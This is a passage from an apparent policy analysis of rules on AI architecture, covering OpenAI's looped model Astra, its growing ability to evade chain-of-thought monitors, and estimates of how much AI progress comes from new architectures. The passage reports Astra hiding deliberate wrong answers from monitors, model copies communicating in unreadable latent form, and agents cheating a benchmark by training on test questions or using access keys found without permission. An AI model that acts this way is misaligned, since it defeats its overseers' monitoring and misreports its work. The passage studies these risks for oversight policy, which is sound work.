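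OpenAI's case for releasing Astra is partly reasonable, because a model that misbehaves less needs less monitoring. But researchers need monitorability to find out whether a model misbehaves less or is only being careful during tests.

OpenAI also wrote that it would not accept further degradation of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that good behaviour in training carries over to new situations. It left itself free to replace chain-of-thought monitoring with other methods. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that this model evaded chain-of-thought monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. Outsiders cannot tell whether the new model came close to the limit, because OpenAI did not say where the limit was.

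### Did the looping cause the decline?

OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes were not specifically responsible for Astra's greater control over its chain of thought. It says nothing similar about Astra's greater ability to work without writing. Shorter and emptier chains of thought account for most of the gap in the ordinary tests, and a model can write less without doing worse only if it can do more of the work internally. OpenAI's assurance therefore doesn't cover the part of the decline in which looping would be most likely to matter.

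The evidence suggests that training increased Astra's control over its chain of thought. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that models struggled to control their chains of thought. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes the accompanying study, in which reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers reduced this control by more than a factor of ten. Astra's control instead grew as reinforcement learning went on. OpenAI is fairly confident that its grading did not put significant direct pressure on the chain of thought, and says it is still looking for the cause. It found that the increase was correlated with the model's improved ability to work without writing out its reasoning. Looping could have contributed indirectly if it improved that ability.

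OpenAI's study of 10 November weakens the claim that architecture is irrelevant. According to Inc. Russia, the researchers examined models from GPT-5 to Astra. Pachocki and his colleagues name pre-training, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data as four factors that shape monitorability. They do not say in their summary whether looping is one of the architectural changes that improved reasoning without a chain of thought, or how much each factor contributed to Astra's decline.

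Pachocki's statement in September is compatible with this. If monitorability falls as pre-training improves, it will fall with any architecture, and looping could still make it fall faster. A rule that only restricted architecture would then slow the decline but not stop it.

OpenAI has not published the numbers needed to work out how much looping contributed. If Astra had twice Sol's depth and repeated layers work as well as new ones, the *Think Fast* fit predicts a sixfold increase, which would be most of the jump that AISI measured. Under the lower estimate, the increase would be 17%, and something else would account for nearly all of the jump. OpenAI could narrow this range by running Astra with fewer loops and repeating the test.

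### A dial that OpenAI could turn up

Several of the experts who spoke to Kahn were less worried about Astra itself than about the precedent. They feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could follow their models' reasoning. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research also raised the possibility of a race towards more and more looping. His colleague Ryan Greenblatt was replying to Pachocki when he warned about a "dial". Pachocki's statement would be true even if OpenAI had set the number of loops low only for now. Greenblatt asked whether the company could get much better performance by running the model at much greater depth, perhaps after a tiny amount of further training, and whether the new architecture would make it natural to add far more depth in the next training run.

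This is the critics' best argument, because it rests on a real difference between looped and ordinary models. At equal depth, there is little reason to think a looped model is harder to monitor, and reusing the same weights may even restrict what it can compute. But a company that wants a deeper ordinary model has to train one, at greater expense, while a company with a looped model can do most of the training with few loops and increase the number later, as Huginn's developers did. If Astra had 50 layers and OpenAI raised the number of loops from 4 to 40, Astra would perform 2,000 layers of computation, 20 times as many as a 100-layer GPT-4.

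However, adding more loops may not improve a model. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* summarizes literature in which the number of loops falls as models get larger, from 32 in Huginn to 2 in Loopie. In one experiment, looped models with 318 million parameters got worse between three and six loops and collapsed at nine. A modified version trained successfully with up to 12 loops, but became unpredictable when it ran more loops than it had trained with. Researchers had also long found that, for the same amount of computation, multiplying a model's parameters improved it more than multiplying its loops by the same factor. Another commenter quoted in the post adds that models with a variable number of loops usually cannot keep a separate attention store for each loop, which makes them less reliable.

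These results make a sudden jump to hundreds of loops less likely, but they come from models far smaller than Astra. The AI-written summary cites no direct test of whether more loops would help at frontier scale. The post's author suggests that recurrent designs become more practical as companies spend more of their computing power on reinforcement learning. OpenAI could answer Greenblatt's first question by experiment. Until it publishes an answer, an assessor cannot treat Astra's current loop setting as its maximum.

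### Three researchers leave OpenAI

In a 2025 position paper, Tomek Korbak and colleagues, including Pachocki, Greenblatt and Shlegeris, asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect monitorability. Korbak and two other co-authors, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, were safety researchers at OpenAI until the company dismissed them around the start of October 2026.

The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) gives the researchers' account. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, the evaluation organisation that investigated the attack on Hugging Face. He said OpenAI told him verbally, without giving details, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him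 he had talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking the company's intellectual property, which he denied. He had been working with other companies on commitments to preserve monitorability. According to the researchers' letter, quoted in Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

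OpenAI replied on 9 October in a statement that appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and a breach of trust beyond what the researchers' letter described. It denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns. It also agreed with the letter that preserving monitorability requires a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI.

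Neither side has published evidence that would let an outsider decide between the two accounts. The episode matters for rules that rely on a company's own measurements, because the employees who make those measurements have to explain them to outsiders and may now be unsure how much they can safely say. It does not cast doubt on Pachocki's figure for Astra's depth, since Korbak and Balesni had both made similar statements in September.

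### Astra under the four forms of rule

If The Information was right, an approved list that excluded looped transformers would have stopped Astra before training, while one that approved "transformer" without qualification would have allowed it. The assessor would have needed OpenAI to confirm the looping and say which layers it affected. Nobody could have written an entry to exclude the training that increased Astra's control over its chain of thought, because OpenAI did not know what had caused the increase.

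Astra would probably have passed a ceiling on opaque serial depth. Redwood's formula gives 82 operations per layer for a typical model, so 200 layers come to 16,400, well below the ceiling of 34,000 suggested earlier. If Pachocki's statement is accurate, Astra would also have passed a ceiling of twice GPT-4's depth. But if the ceiling applied to the most loops Astra could use productively, and that was 40, the 50-layer version would reach 164,000, well over 34,000. To decide with confidence, the assessor would need to know the number of layers, the maximum number of productive loops, and whether the loops share an attention store.

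Hubinger's gate would block any model that could carry out sophisticated sabotage without a monitor catching it. Whether a model passes depends on the monitor and on what counts as sabotage. If deliberate underperformance counts, Astra fails, because it hid its wrong answers from both the specialised chain-of-thought monitor and the first layer of OpenAI's production system. Sol would pass with the specialised monitor but fail with the production system, which caught almost none of either model's deliberate errors in the multiple-choice test. If only active sabotage counts, Astra might pass with a specialised monitor that sees everything. The testers would have to agree on an acceptable error rate and find a stronger monitor, since the gate calls for one about as capable as the model and OpenAI used Sol for the ordinary tests. AISI could not complete its own tests of how well Astra can be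 monitored on longer agentic tasks.

A basic disclosure rule would have let OpenAI release Astra, and the company published more unfavourable results than such a rule might have required. It did not publish an outside check on how much latent reasoning the architecture allows, which is part of Redwood's fuller scheme. That scheme also covers research prototypes, so OpenAI would probably have had to report on looped models while it could still easily drop the design.

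## Estimating the cost: how much AI progress comes from new architectures

If an approved list had excluded looped transformers, OpenAI would have lost whatever looping added to Astra, but outsiders don't know how much that was. Across the field as a whole, researchers have estimated how much of AI's progress came from bigger training runs and how much from better ways of using computing power. A rule-maker can use these estimates to judge roughly how much progress would be lost by giving up new architectures.

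### Effective compute and its parts

Researchers usually measure AI progress in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms. If a new method matches an old model with a third of the compute, a developer who switches to it and uses as much compute as before triples its effective compute.

A developer can increase effective compute in four ways: buying more chips or running them for longer, adopting a better architecture, improving its training method, or training on better data. Improvements to the training method include a better optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights) and a better split of the budget between model size and amount of text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses only three headings, compute, algorithms and data, and many estimates of "algorithmic progress" also include gains from data. None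 of these totals isolates the gains from architecture, which a rule-maker needs to know.

Researchers separate the parts by observation or experiment. In an observational study, they collect the release dates, training compute and test scores of many models, and work out how fast the compute needed for a given score has fallen. This covers large models, but a release date doesn't show whether a model improved because of its architecture or its data. In an ablation experiment, they put one old component back into a modern model and measure how much more compute the older version needs. This identifies the cause, but it is usually too expensive to run on large models.

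### From a steady trend to one large change

The standard observational estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They used about 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and started from a known relationship between a model's error in predicting text, its number of parameters N and its number of training tokens D:

error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that no model can remove, and the other letters are constants fitted to data. They then assumed that better algorithms act like extra parameters and data, and that this effect grows exponentially with time. In the best fit, the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The compute needed therefore fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year, which later writers usually round to 3. Growth in compute contributed more to progress than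 algorithms did.

The fit treats all developers as equally skilled at any given date, which they are not. Ho discusses this in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. He cites a critic's argument that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to identify the individual changes behind the trend, a 22,000-fold gain over the period. They tested activation functions, optimizers, ways of encoding a token's position and other components on small transformers. Most changes improved efficiency less than twofold, and the gains overlapped. Together with the move to the transformer itself, the changes gave a 7.9-fold gain, compared with the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying the separate results.

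Gundlach and colleagues then compared transformers with the LSTM, an older network that reads text one token at a time and carries a summary forward. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a more demanding one, so its advantage grows with scale. They extended the two curves to 2023 training budgets and got the following breakdown. The shares are calculated on logarithms because the gains multiply.

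| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early transformer | 352× | 72% |
| A better balance between model size and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else they counted, including mixture of experts | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360× | 100% |

Their largest model had 29 million parameters, and they extended the LSTM curve to about five orders of magnitude more compute than their LSTM experiments used. The total is also 6.5 times smaller than 22,000, a gap they suggest could be due to better data, better tokenizers or many small innovations they didn't test. When they varied the difference between the curves by 25%, the two largest changes still accounted for most of the total, so the ranking is more reliable than the numbers.

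A rule-maker could easily misread the 72%, because a developer that had adopted the transformer by 2018 got more out of it each year simply by training larger models, and a rule that approved the transformer would still have allowed this. Gundlach and colleagues tested a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers, whose efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs but not at all when measured against ordinary transformers. On their figures, a rule adopted in 2018 would have made training less efficient by at most a factor of 2.6 by 2023, plus whatever share of the unexplained 6.5 was architectural. If the rule had been adopted in 2016, with only LSTMs on the approved list, the loss would have been a factor of 352.

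### Why recent estimates run from 3 to 60 times a year

In December 2025 two new estimates appeared, both higher than the old one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale. They modelled capability as

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where b stands for the quality of a model's algorithms. To find k, they looked at families of models that a developer had trained in the same way at several sizes. They had enough data for only three, all from Meta's Llama series, and the average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6 a year. Two of the Llama families imply a factor of 4 or 5 and the third implies 20. With the statistical uncertainty, the range is 1 to 50.

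The higher estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which uses a simpler method. For each of several test scores, the author plotted the models that reached the score with less training compute than any earlier model, and measured how fast this minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. Across scores, the median fall was a factor of 16 a year and a weighted average was about 60. His overall guess was a factor of 20 a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

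The estimates differ in large part because they measure different things. MIRI's figure measures catch-up, or how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls after someone first reaches it. Developers who are catching up can train small models on the outputs of the first large one. The *Rosetta Stone* estimate excludes models known to have been trained this way and is meant to measure how much further the best developers could get with the same compute. The 2024 study covered only pre-training and scored models on how well they predicted text. MIRI's estimate includes gains from reasoning training but not the extra compute that reasoning models use to answer, which makes recent models look more efficient.

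The data are also thin. The individual slopes behind MIRI's figure range from about 2× to about 30,000× a year. A commenter on the full post objected that two wastefully trained models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, were driving the result. The author removed both and got an average of 44× and the same median of 16×. The commenter withdrew that objection but still thought the method unreliable. *Rosetta Stone* reports a median of 10×, with a range from 2× to 400×, from almost the same method in an appendix, but treats it as less reliable than its main approach.

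Prices offer a partial check. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that, excluding the effect of falling hardware costs, the price of running models at a fixed level of ability falls at a rate close to the 2024 estimate for pre-training. Ho's own guess, which includes reasoning training, is now about 10x a year, with an 80% range of 2x to 50x.

Progress at the frontier matters more than catch-up when estimating how much a design rule would slow AI progress. A rule on architecture would still let developers train small models on the outputs of large ones, which is a gain from data. So the higher an estimate of yearly progress, the more of that progress probably comes from things the rule allows.

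### Working out the price

Suppose compute grows by a factor c each year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor g. Effective compute then grows by c × g, and its logarithm by ln c + ln g. If new architectures account for a share s of ln g, a rule that excludes them all removes this fraction of yearly growth:

s·ln g / (ln c + ln g)

If c = 5, g = 3 and s = 0.3, the architectural part of growth is 0.3 × ln 3 = 0.33 and the total is ln 5 + ln 3 = 2.71, so the rule removes about 12% of growth. The developer loses 1.5 months of progress a year, and its effective compute grows 10.8-fold instead of 15-fold. If g = 6 and s = 0.7, with c unchanged, the rule removes about 37% of growth. The developer then loses 4.4 months a year, and its effective compute grows 8.6-fold instead of 30-fold.

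| Case | c | g | s | Growth removed | Months lost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older estimate of efficiency, low share | 5 | 3 | 0.3 | 12% | 1.5 |
| *Rosetta Stone* estimate, high share | 5 | 6 | 0.7 | 37% | 4.4 |
| MIRI's overall guess, mostly from data and reasoning training | 5 | 20 | 0.2 | 13% | 1.6 |
| Slower growth in compute | 2 | 3 | 0.3 | 18% | 2.2 |
| Algorithmic research ten times as fast | 5 | 3^10 | 0.3 | 26% | 3.1 |

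MIRI's efficiency figure is the highest of the three, but the loss in that row is small because architecture is assumed to supply only a fifth of the gains. Nobody has measured s directly for any of these cases, and the result depends more on s than on g.

Compute may not keep growing fivefold. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) forecast that growth would slow by around 2029, as investment or chip factories reached their limits. Better algorithms would then account for a larger share of progress, so giving up a given share of them would reduce progress by a larger proportion. The effect may be smaller than the table suggests, because algorithmic gains that depend on scale would slow too.

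The last row matters most for this proposal, since the rule is meant for a period when AI systems speed up research. The row uses the tenfold speed-up from *AI 2027* and assumes that compute keeps growing at its old rate. As g rises, ln c becomes a small part of the total and the loss approaches s. With s = 0.7 instead of 0.3, the loss in that row would be 61%. An estimate based on today's rates of progress would therefore be too low for a period of fast automated research, unless shortages of compute for experiments kept algorithmic progress from accelerating much. Ho thinks such shortages will probably slow it a lot.

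Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, give a reason to expect a smaller slowdown. They analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and separated the effects of compute, progress shared by the whole field, each developer's own advantage and the peculiarities of individual models. Shared progress multiplied effective compute by 7.5 over the period, while the compute behind the top-scoring model rose by a factor of nearly 5,000. On a logarithmic scale, shared progress is 19% of the combined growth. Even if all of it had come from architecture, giving it up would have slowed progress by about 2.3 months a year. But a new architecture often starts as one company's secret, and the study counts secrets separately, as part of the developer's advantage. It found that some developers got up to 61 times as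 much out of their compute as others, mainly with smaller models.

### What share comes from architecture

The 72% from Gundlach and colleagues is the main evidence for a high s. They also report the 2024 study's estimate of a 60-fold gain from the transformer, which would be 41% of the logarithm of 22,000. Both figures cover a period that included the largest architectural change in the field's history, and neither measures how much developers have gained from new architectures since.

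Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran the most direct experiment, which covers a later period, 2019 to 2025. For each year, they took a published recipe for building and training a model and a public collection of training text. They trained small models on combinations of the two and compared their scores on ten fairly easy tests. Over the whole period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. On a logarithmic scale, recipes therefore account for 1.31 / (1.31 + 2.48), or about 34%, of the combined gain. This is an upper limit on architecture's share in this experiment, because the recipes also include better optimizers and learning schedules.

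The experiment probably understates what architecture contributes at the frontier. As Patel and Han point out, many changes to models were valuable because they let developers use far more compute without training becoming unstable or running out of memory. The experiment's largest runs used 10^19 operations, which is too few to show this. Small models may also benefit more from carefully chosen data than large ones do.

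Ho gives a reason to doubt that new architectures account for a large share of recent progress. OpenAI's GPT-2 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart. If efficiency had grown tenfold a year, the later model would be about a million times as efficient, yet the two architectures don't look different enough to account for that. He thinks better data and the growing returns from a few older changes explain much of the difference. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that data was the main source of progress, but he notes that large developers had recently begun to adopt bigger architectural changes than in 2022–2024, including a new form of attention at DeepSeek.

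This evidence makes 0.3 a reasonable guess for an ordinary year since the transformer, though it may be high. A share of 0.7 fits a decade that includes a change as big as the transformer. The second row of the table applies that share to every year, so it is a pessimistic case.

The relevant share also depends on the form of the rule, because s should count only the architectures that the rule excludes. For example, an LSTM's opaque serial depth grows with the length of the text, while a transformer's barely does. A ceiling on depth would therefore have allowed the transformer and might have excluded the LSTM. A list containing only LSTMs would have blocked the transformer and lost its large efficiency gains, even though the transformer left less room for hidden reasoning.

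### A change as large as the transformer

The loss of 1.5 months a year is an average, and architectural progress has been uneven. Gundlach and colleagues describe long periods of small refinements interrupted by rare transitions. A rule on architecture might therefore delay progress very little in most years, then delay it more in one year than in all the others combined.

Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* puts the transformer's gain at 10 to 50 times at large scale. If effective compute normally grows 15-fold a year, a 10-fold improvement equals ln 10 / ln 15 = 0.85 years, or about ten months of progress. A 50-fold improvement equals about 17 months, and the 352-fold gain in Gundlach's extrapolation about 26. If the chance of missing a 50-fold improvement were 5% in any year, the expected loss would be less than one month a year. That average would be of little use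 to a government deciding what to do in the year the improvement arrived, when the loss from missing it would be the full 17 months.

A rule-maker may not know that such a year has come. The advantage of a design can grow with scale, and Epoch notes that some changes that help large models do little for small ones or even make them worse. If developers are allowed to test excluded designs only on small models, they may never learn how much those designs would help large ones. Small tests can also overstate a design's benefit. Ho cites an OpenAI researcher who helped pre-train GPT-4.5 and said that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. The first impressive result from an excluded design is therefore weak evidence that the rule has begun to slow progress substantially.

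### What AI-run searches have found so far

Automated research would change this estimate if it made large architectural discoveries more likely. Computers have searched for better network designs for years, but *Language Modeling by Language Models* (2025) explains that older methods mostly chose from a fixed set of components. A language model can propose components outside that set because it can write new code and draw on the research literature.

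*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, which ran 1,773 experiments on linear attention, a family of designs that replace the transformer's growing record of earlier tokens with a fixed-size memory. The paper reports 105 architectures that beat the previous best. The top one improved on an earlier design, DeltaNet, by nearly three times as much as the human-designed Mamba2 had.

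*Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An and colleagues, October 2026) describes a more selective search by 16 research agents, all running on GPT-6 Astra. Each agent had a profile from a different discipline, such as Bayesian filtering or dynamical systems, kept private notes, and could see the team's results. In each of 80 rounds, a scheduler picked one agent to propose a change, favouring agents with recent successes but sometimes choosing others. Two reviewers checked the proposal. If they approved it, another agent wrote the code, and the system trained a model with 150 million parameters from scratch. Every candidate had the same compute budget, so a design that needed more compute per token was trained on less text.

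The best design added a second, simpler memory to an existing model, Gated DeltaNet-2. At 1.3 billion parameters, almost nine times the size at which the agents found it, the design still beat the original at predicting text, answering common-sense questions and retrieving facts from a passage. This is good evidence that AI systems can find architectural improvements that still help in somewhat larger models. Safety researchers would have to check the new memory for hidden information too, so a design rule would delay this sort of change.

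But the agents could alter only the module that stores and retrieves earlier information, not the number of layers, their width or the rest of the network. A candidate could take at most 1.2 times as long per training step as the original. Such a search could improve linear attention but couldn't replace the overall design of the network the way the transformer did. When Liu and colleagues removed the disciplinary profiles, the search stopped improving early. This suggests that copies of one model tend to have similar ideas. If so, running more copies would increase the chance of a radical discovery less than proportionally.

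*Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) found a similar limit. A language model's proposals improved a design quickly, but the improvement then levelled off. A conventional search within the space the model had laid out found further gains, mainly from the architecture rather than the training recipe. *AutoResearch-RL* (2026) claims that an agent editing training code beat human experts on a small benchmark and will provably reach the best possible result. The proof covers only configurations that the agent's edits can reach, so a very different design might do better.

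None of these systems found an improvement close in size to the transformer. Their results make it likely that automated research will produce more of the modest architectural gains that people now find slowly, which would raise both g and s and therefore the progress lost to the rule each year. The evidence on rare, large changes is much weaker, because the searches used small models and mostly stayed near known designs. An automated laboratory with more freedom and compute might do better, although it would have to train candidates at several sizes to find a design whose advantage grows with scale. Some large gains would be visible in small models. In Gundlach's experiments, the transformer was already about eight times as efficient as the LSTM at a modest level of performance. If a rule had excluded the transformer but let designers test it on small models, those tests would probably have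 revealed a loss of that size.

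## What can still improve when the architecture is fixed

A developer restricted to approved architectures could still train its models on better data and more reinforcement-learning tasks, give them more time to reason and better tools and scaffolding, run more copies together, and write faster code. AI systems can already do much of this work, and some of it requires no training.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveys techniques that developers apply after a model's main training run, and estimates how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement. A technique has a compute-equivalent gain of 5 if it improves a model as much as training with five times the compute would. Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and many were above 20. For example, Toolformer, a model with 6.7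 billion parameters that could use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on several tests, although GPT-3 was trained with about 20 times as much compute.

The extra training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original run. But many of the gains applied only to particular kinds of task, and Davidson and colleagues calculated them from other researchers' published results.

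### Better and synthetic data

A model learns more from the same amount of training when its data is better. Developers filter out poor web pages, pay experts to write problems and solutions, and use existing models to generate more examples, called synthetic data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge points out that Qwen3 has almost the same architecture and training setup as the older Llama 2 but performs far better. He credits this almost entirely to Qwen3's training data, which is larger and closer to the tasks that people test models on. He admits that he is arguing from experience, without detailed evidence. He proposed an experiment to settle the question, much like the one Patel and Han later ran for *Pretraining progress is mostly data*.

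Patel and Han found larger gains from data than from model recipes, and the two effects were mostly independent. The sum of one effect for the data and one for the recipe explained 88% of the variation in scores. A developer that had kept its old design would therefore have got most of the benefit of the new data.

In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho doubts that better data can account for all of the measured progress. Some studies try to exclude models trained on synthetic data or on other models' outputs, and still find very fast progress. Part of the gain may also come from training models to do well on benchmarks. Millidge suspects that Llama 2 knows more than Qwen3 about obscure internet forums, which nobody measures. The supply of better data is also uncertain, because most of the collections that Patel and Han used were selected from the same web scrape, and Patel and Han did not test synthetic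 data. Millidge's claim therefore has good support for small models but remains unproven for the largest.

Ryan Greenblatt told Patel and Han that automated researchers could make many of these data improvements by trial and error. *PostTrainBench* (2026) tests a version of this by giving an AI agent a pre-trained model and ten hours on one chip to raise the model's score on a target test. According to *TrainExplorer* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol raised a small Qwen model's average over seven tests from 4.5% to 36.5%, compared with 44.8% for the version made by Qwen's own developers. Some agents on *PostTrainBench* cheated by training on the test questions, downloading a finished model, or using access keys they had found to generate data without permission. An inspector who checked only the architecture would have missed both the improvements and the cheating.

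*Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) goes a step further and trains models to be better at this job.

### New tasks for reinforcement learning

A reinforcement-learning environment consists of a task, a place to carry it out, and a grader. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, on 1,700 expert-written tasks. In 1,000 of them, the model had to change an existing program. Hidden tests checked the requested features, and other tests checked that the rest of the program still worked. A model that passed 3 of 12 feature checks scored 0.25, while one that passed all 12 but broke something else scored zero.

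The researchers left the architecture alone and trained only a small set of added weights. After one pass through the training tasks, the model's score rose from 31.0% to 43.4% on DeepSWE, a test of adding features to software, and from 67.4% to 82.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work. It also completed 5 of 20 large software projects, up from 1, although the training tasks were all much shorter. The researchers work for Surge AI, which supplied the tasks, and they ran the trained model only once on each test. Still, it improved on all six tests, including four that came out after Surge had collected the tasks.

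Most of the original model's failures on DeepSWE were near misses, with the median failed attempt passing 86% of the checks on the requested features. Mehta and colleagues conclude that the training mainly taught the model to finish what it started. This ability would help with harmful projects as much as with useful ones.

### Longer reasoning at use

A developer can also use more computing power each time the model works on a problem. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, did this with three models on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. The model wrote a solution, improved it, checked it step by step and listed the errors. It then corrected them and checked again, and the procedure accepted a proof only after it passed five checks. One of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, almost always used all 32,768 of its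 reasoning tokens on the first attempt, so each further step let it continue with another 32,768.

With this procedure, each model solved five of the six problems and scored about 86%. The models had scored between 21% and 38% when they wrote 32 solutions per problem and picked the best. Huang and Yang could repeat the whole procedure until it produced an acceptable proof, so some of the gain came from extra attempts. In an independent test on a university competition, the procedure raised Gemini's score from 57.7% to 94.5%. A year later, *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) reported a gold-medal score from a similar system that used no external tools, although its developers had also trained the models further.

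This is the least troubling way to gain capability under a design rule, because the additional reasoning is text that a monitor can read.

### Tools and scaffolding

Researchers who test agents usually call the scaffolding a harness. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compared two harnesses on unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. With the standard harness, Astra carried forward only the notes it selected. The other used OpenAI's context management, which preserved the model's reasoning between requests and condensed long histories. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's context management, and the better result cost about $7,000 less.

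| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's context management |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains a similar jump by the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Much of the gain therefore came from removing these limits, which a developer could do only once.

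ARC Prize calls the preserved reasoning "opaque" because outsiders can't see it. OpenAI describes it as private messages, so the company's own monitors can presumably read it. Even the visible notes were becoming harder to follow, because Astra invented a shorthand for the games, with entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". ARC Prize could decipher these, but a monitor would have to learn a new notation for each task.

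In software engineering, changing the harness often makes little difference. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three widely used harnesses and also repeated runs without changing anything. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real programs, switching harnesses typically changed the result on 13% of tasks, the same share as rerunning with the same harness. However, one harness scored 14 points higher than another with one DeepSeek model, but 8 to 9 points lower than both alternatives with a Qwen model on a larger set of tasks. *When Agents Fail* (2026) found an 18-point difference between two harnesses for one model on Terminal-Bench 2.

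The results are easier to reconcile if a harness matters mainly when it removes a specific obstacle. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) describes an experiment in which a researcher, Lewis, gave a model little room for context and changed only how the harness managed that context. The model went from solving 43 of 169 tasks to solving 72. Stronger models seem to have fewer such obstacles. *Beyond the Model* (2026) reports that the OpenHands harness's advantage over a minimal one fell from 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 5.5 with Claude 4 Sonnet.

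Models can also improve their own harnesses. In *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three models studied their failures and proposed small edits to their instructions, tools or procedures. On Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks whose records the models had not seen, success rose from 40.5% to 61.9% for one model and by about 14 percentage points for each of the other two. The researchers also used scores on these tasks to choose which edits to keep, so the gains on entirely new tasks may be smaller.

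### Many instances working together

Several copies of a model can divide up a task, criticise each other's work and combine their answers. They normally communicate in text, which is slow but leaves a record. Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, removed most of that record without further training. Each copy reasoned in latent thoughts, as Coconut does, for up to 80 steps, then passed its stored attention keys and values to the next copy. Only the last copy wrote any text. Compared with copies that communicated in text, the system used 71% to 84% fewer tokens and ran about four times as fast. The researchers report accuracy gains of up to 14.6%.

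In *Think Before You Speak*, Khare (2026) passed stored numbers between different models, also without training, and improved accuracy by up to 8.6 points over a single model.

Zou and colleagues used ordinary Qwen3 and Llama 3 transformers, which would be on almost any approved list. Yet if a 100-layer model ran for 80 steps without producing anything readable, it would do about 8,000 layers of opaque computation. A limit on opaque serial depth would catch this, but only if the assessor calculated depth for the system as the company runs it, including what copies of the model send to each other.

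### Faster code

Faster code acts like extra compute in the cost formula, because it lets the same chips do more training or run more copies of a model. If engineers double the speed at which a model produces tokens, the company can make twice as many attempts at each problem on the same budget.

AI agents can already do some of this engineering. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each succeeded 75.5% of the time on the 53 tasks in *SWE-Serve* (2026), which concern the software that runs models for users. These scores don't measure how much faster agents could make a leading company's own systems, which skilled engineers have already tuned.

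### A cheaper rule that protects less

A rule on architecture leaves all these improvements available, so it probably limits progress less than the word "restriction" suggests. Patel and Han add that pre-training is no longer the most important question for overall progress, because so many of the past two years' gains came from reinforcement learning. The gains from these improvements will not simply add up, though. Better scaffolding helps strong models less, the web contains a limited amount of good text, and Davidson and colleagues did not know how much improvement their techniques could provide together.

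For the same reason, the rule gives less protection than supporters might hope. A vetted design can become much more dangerous through new tasks, longer reasoning or better scaffolding, and other people can add some of these after its release. A tester who ran Astra at low effort in the standard harness would have recorded 17.5%, although the model could score 98.0% at the same effort in a different harness. Vetting should therefore use the best scaffolding available. Davidson and colleagues also suggest a "safety buffer", in which protective measures start below the capability level considered hazardous, to leave room for later improvements.

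The safety tools can also weaken without a change of architecture. Astra's control over its chain of thought grew during reinforcement learning, and Zou's models stopped writing down most of their work.

### Telling a routine change from a new method

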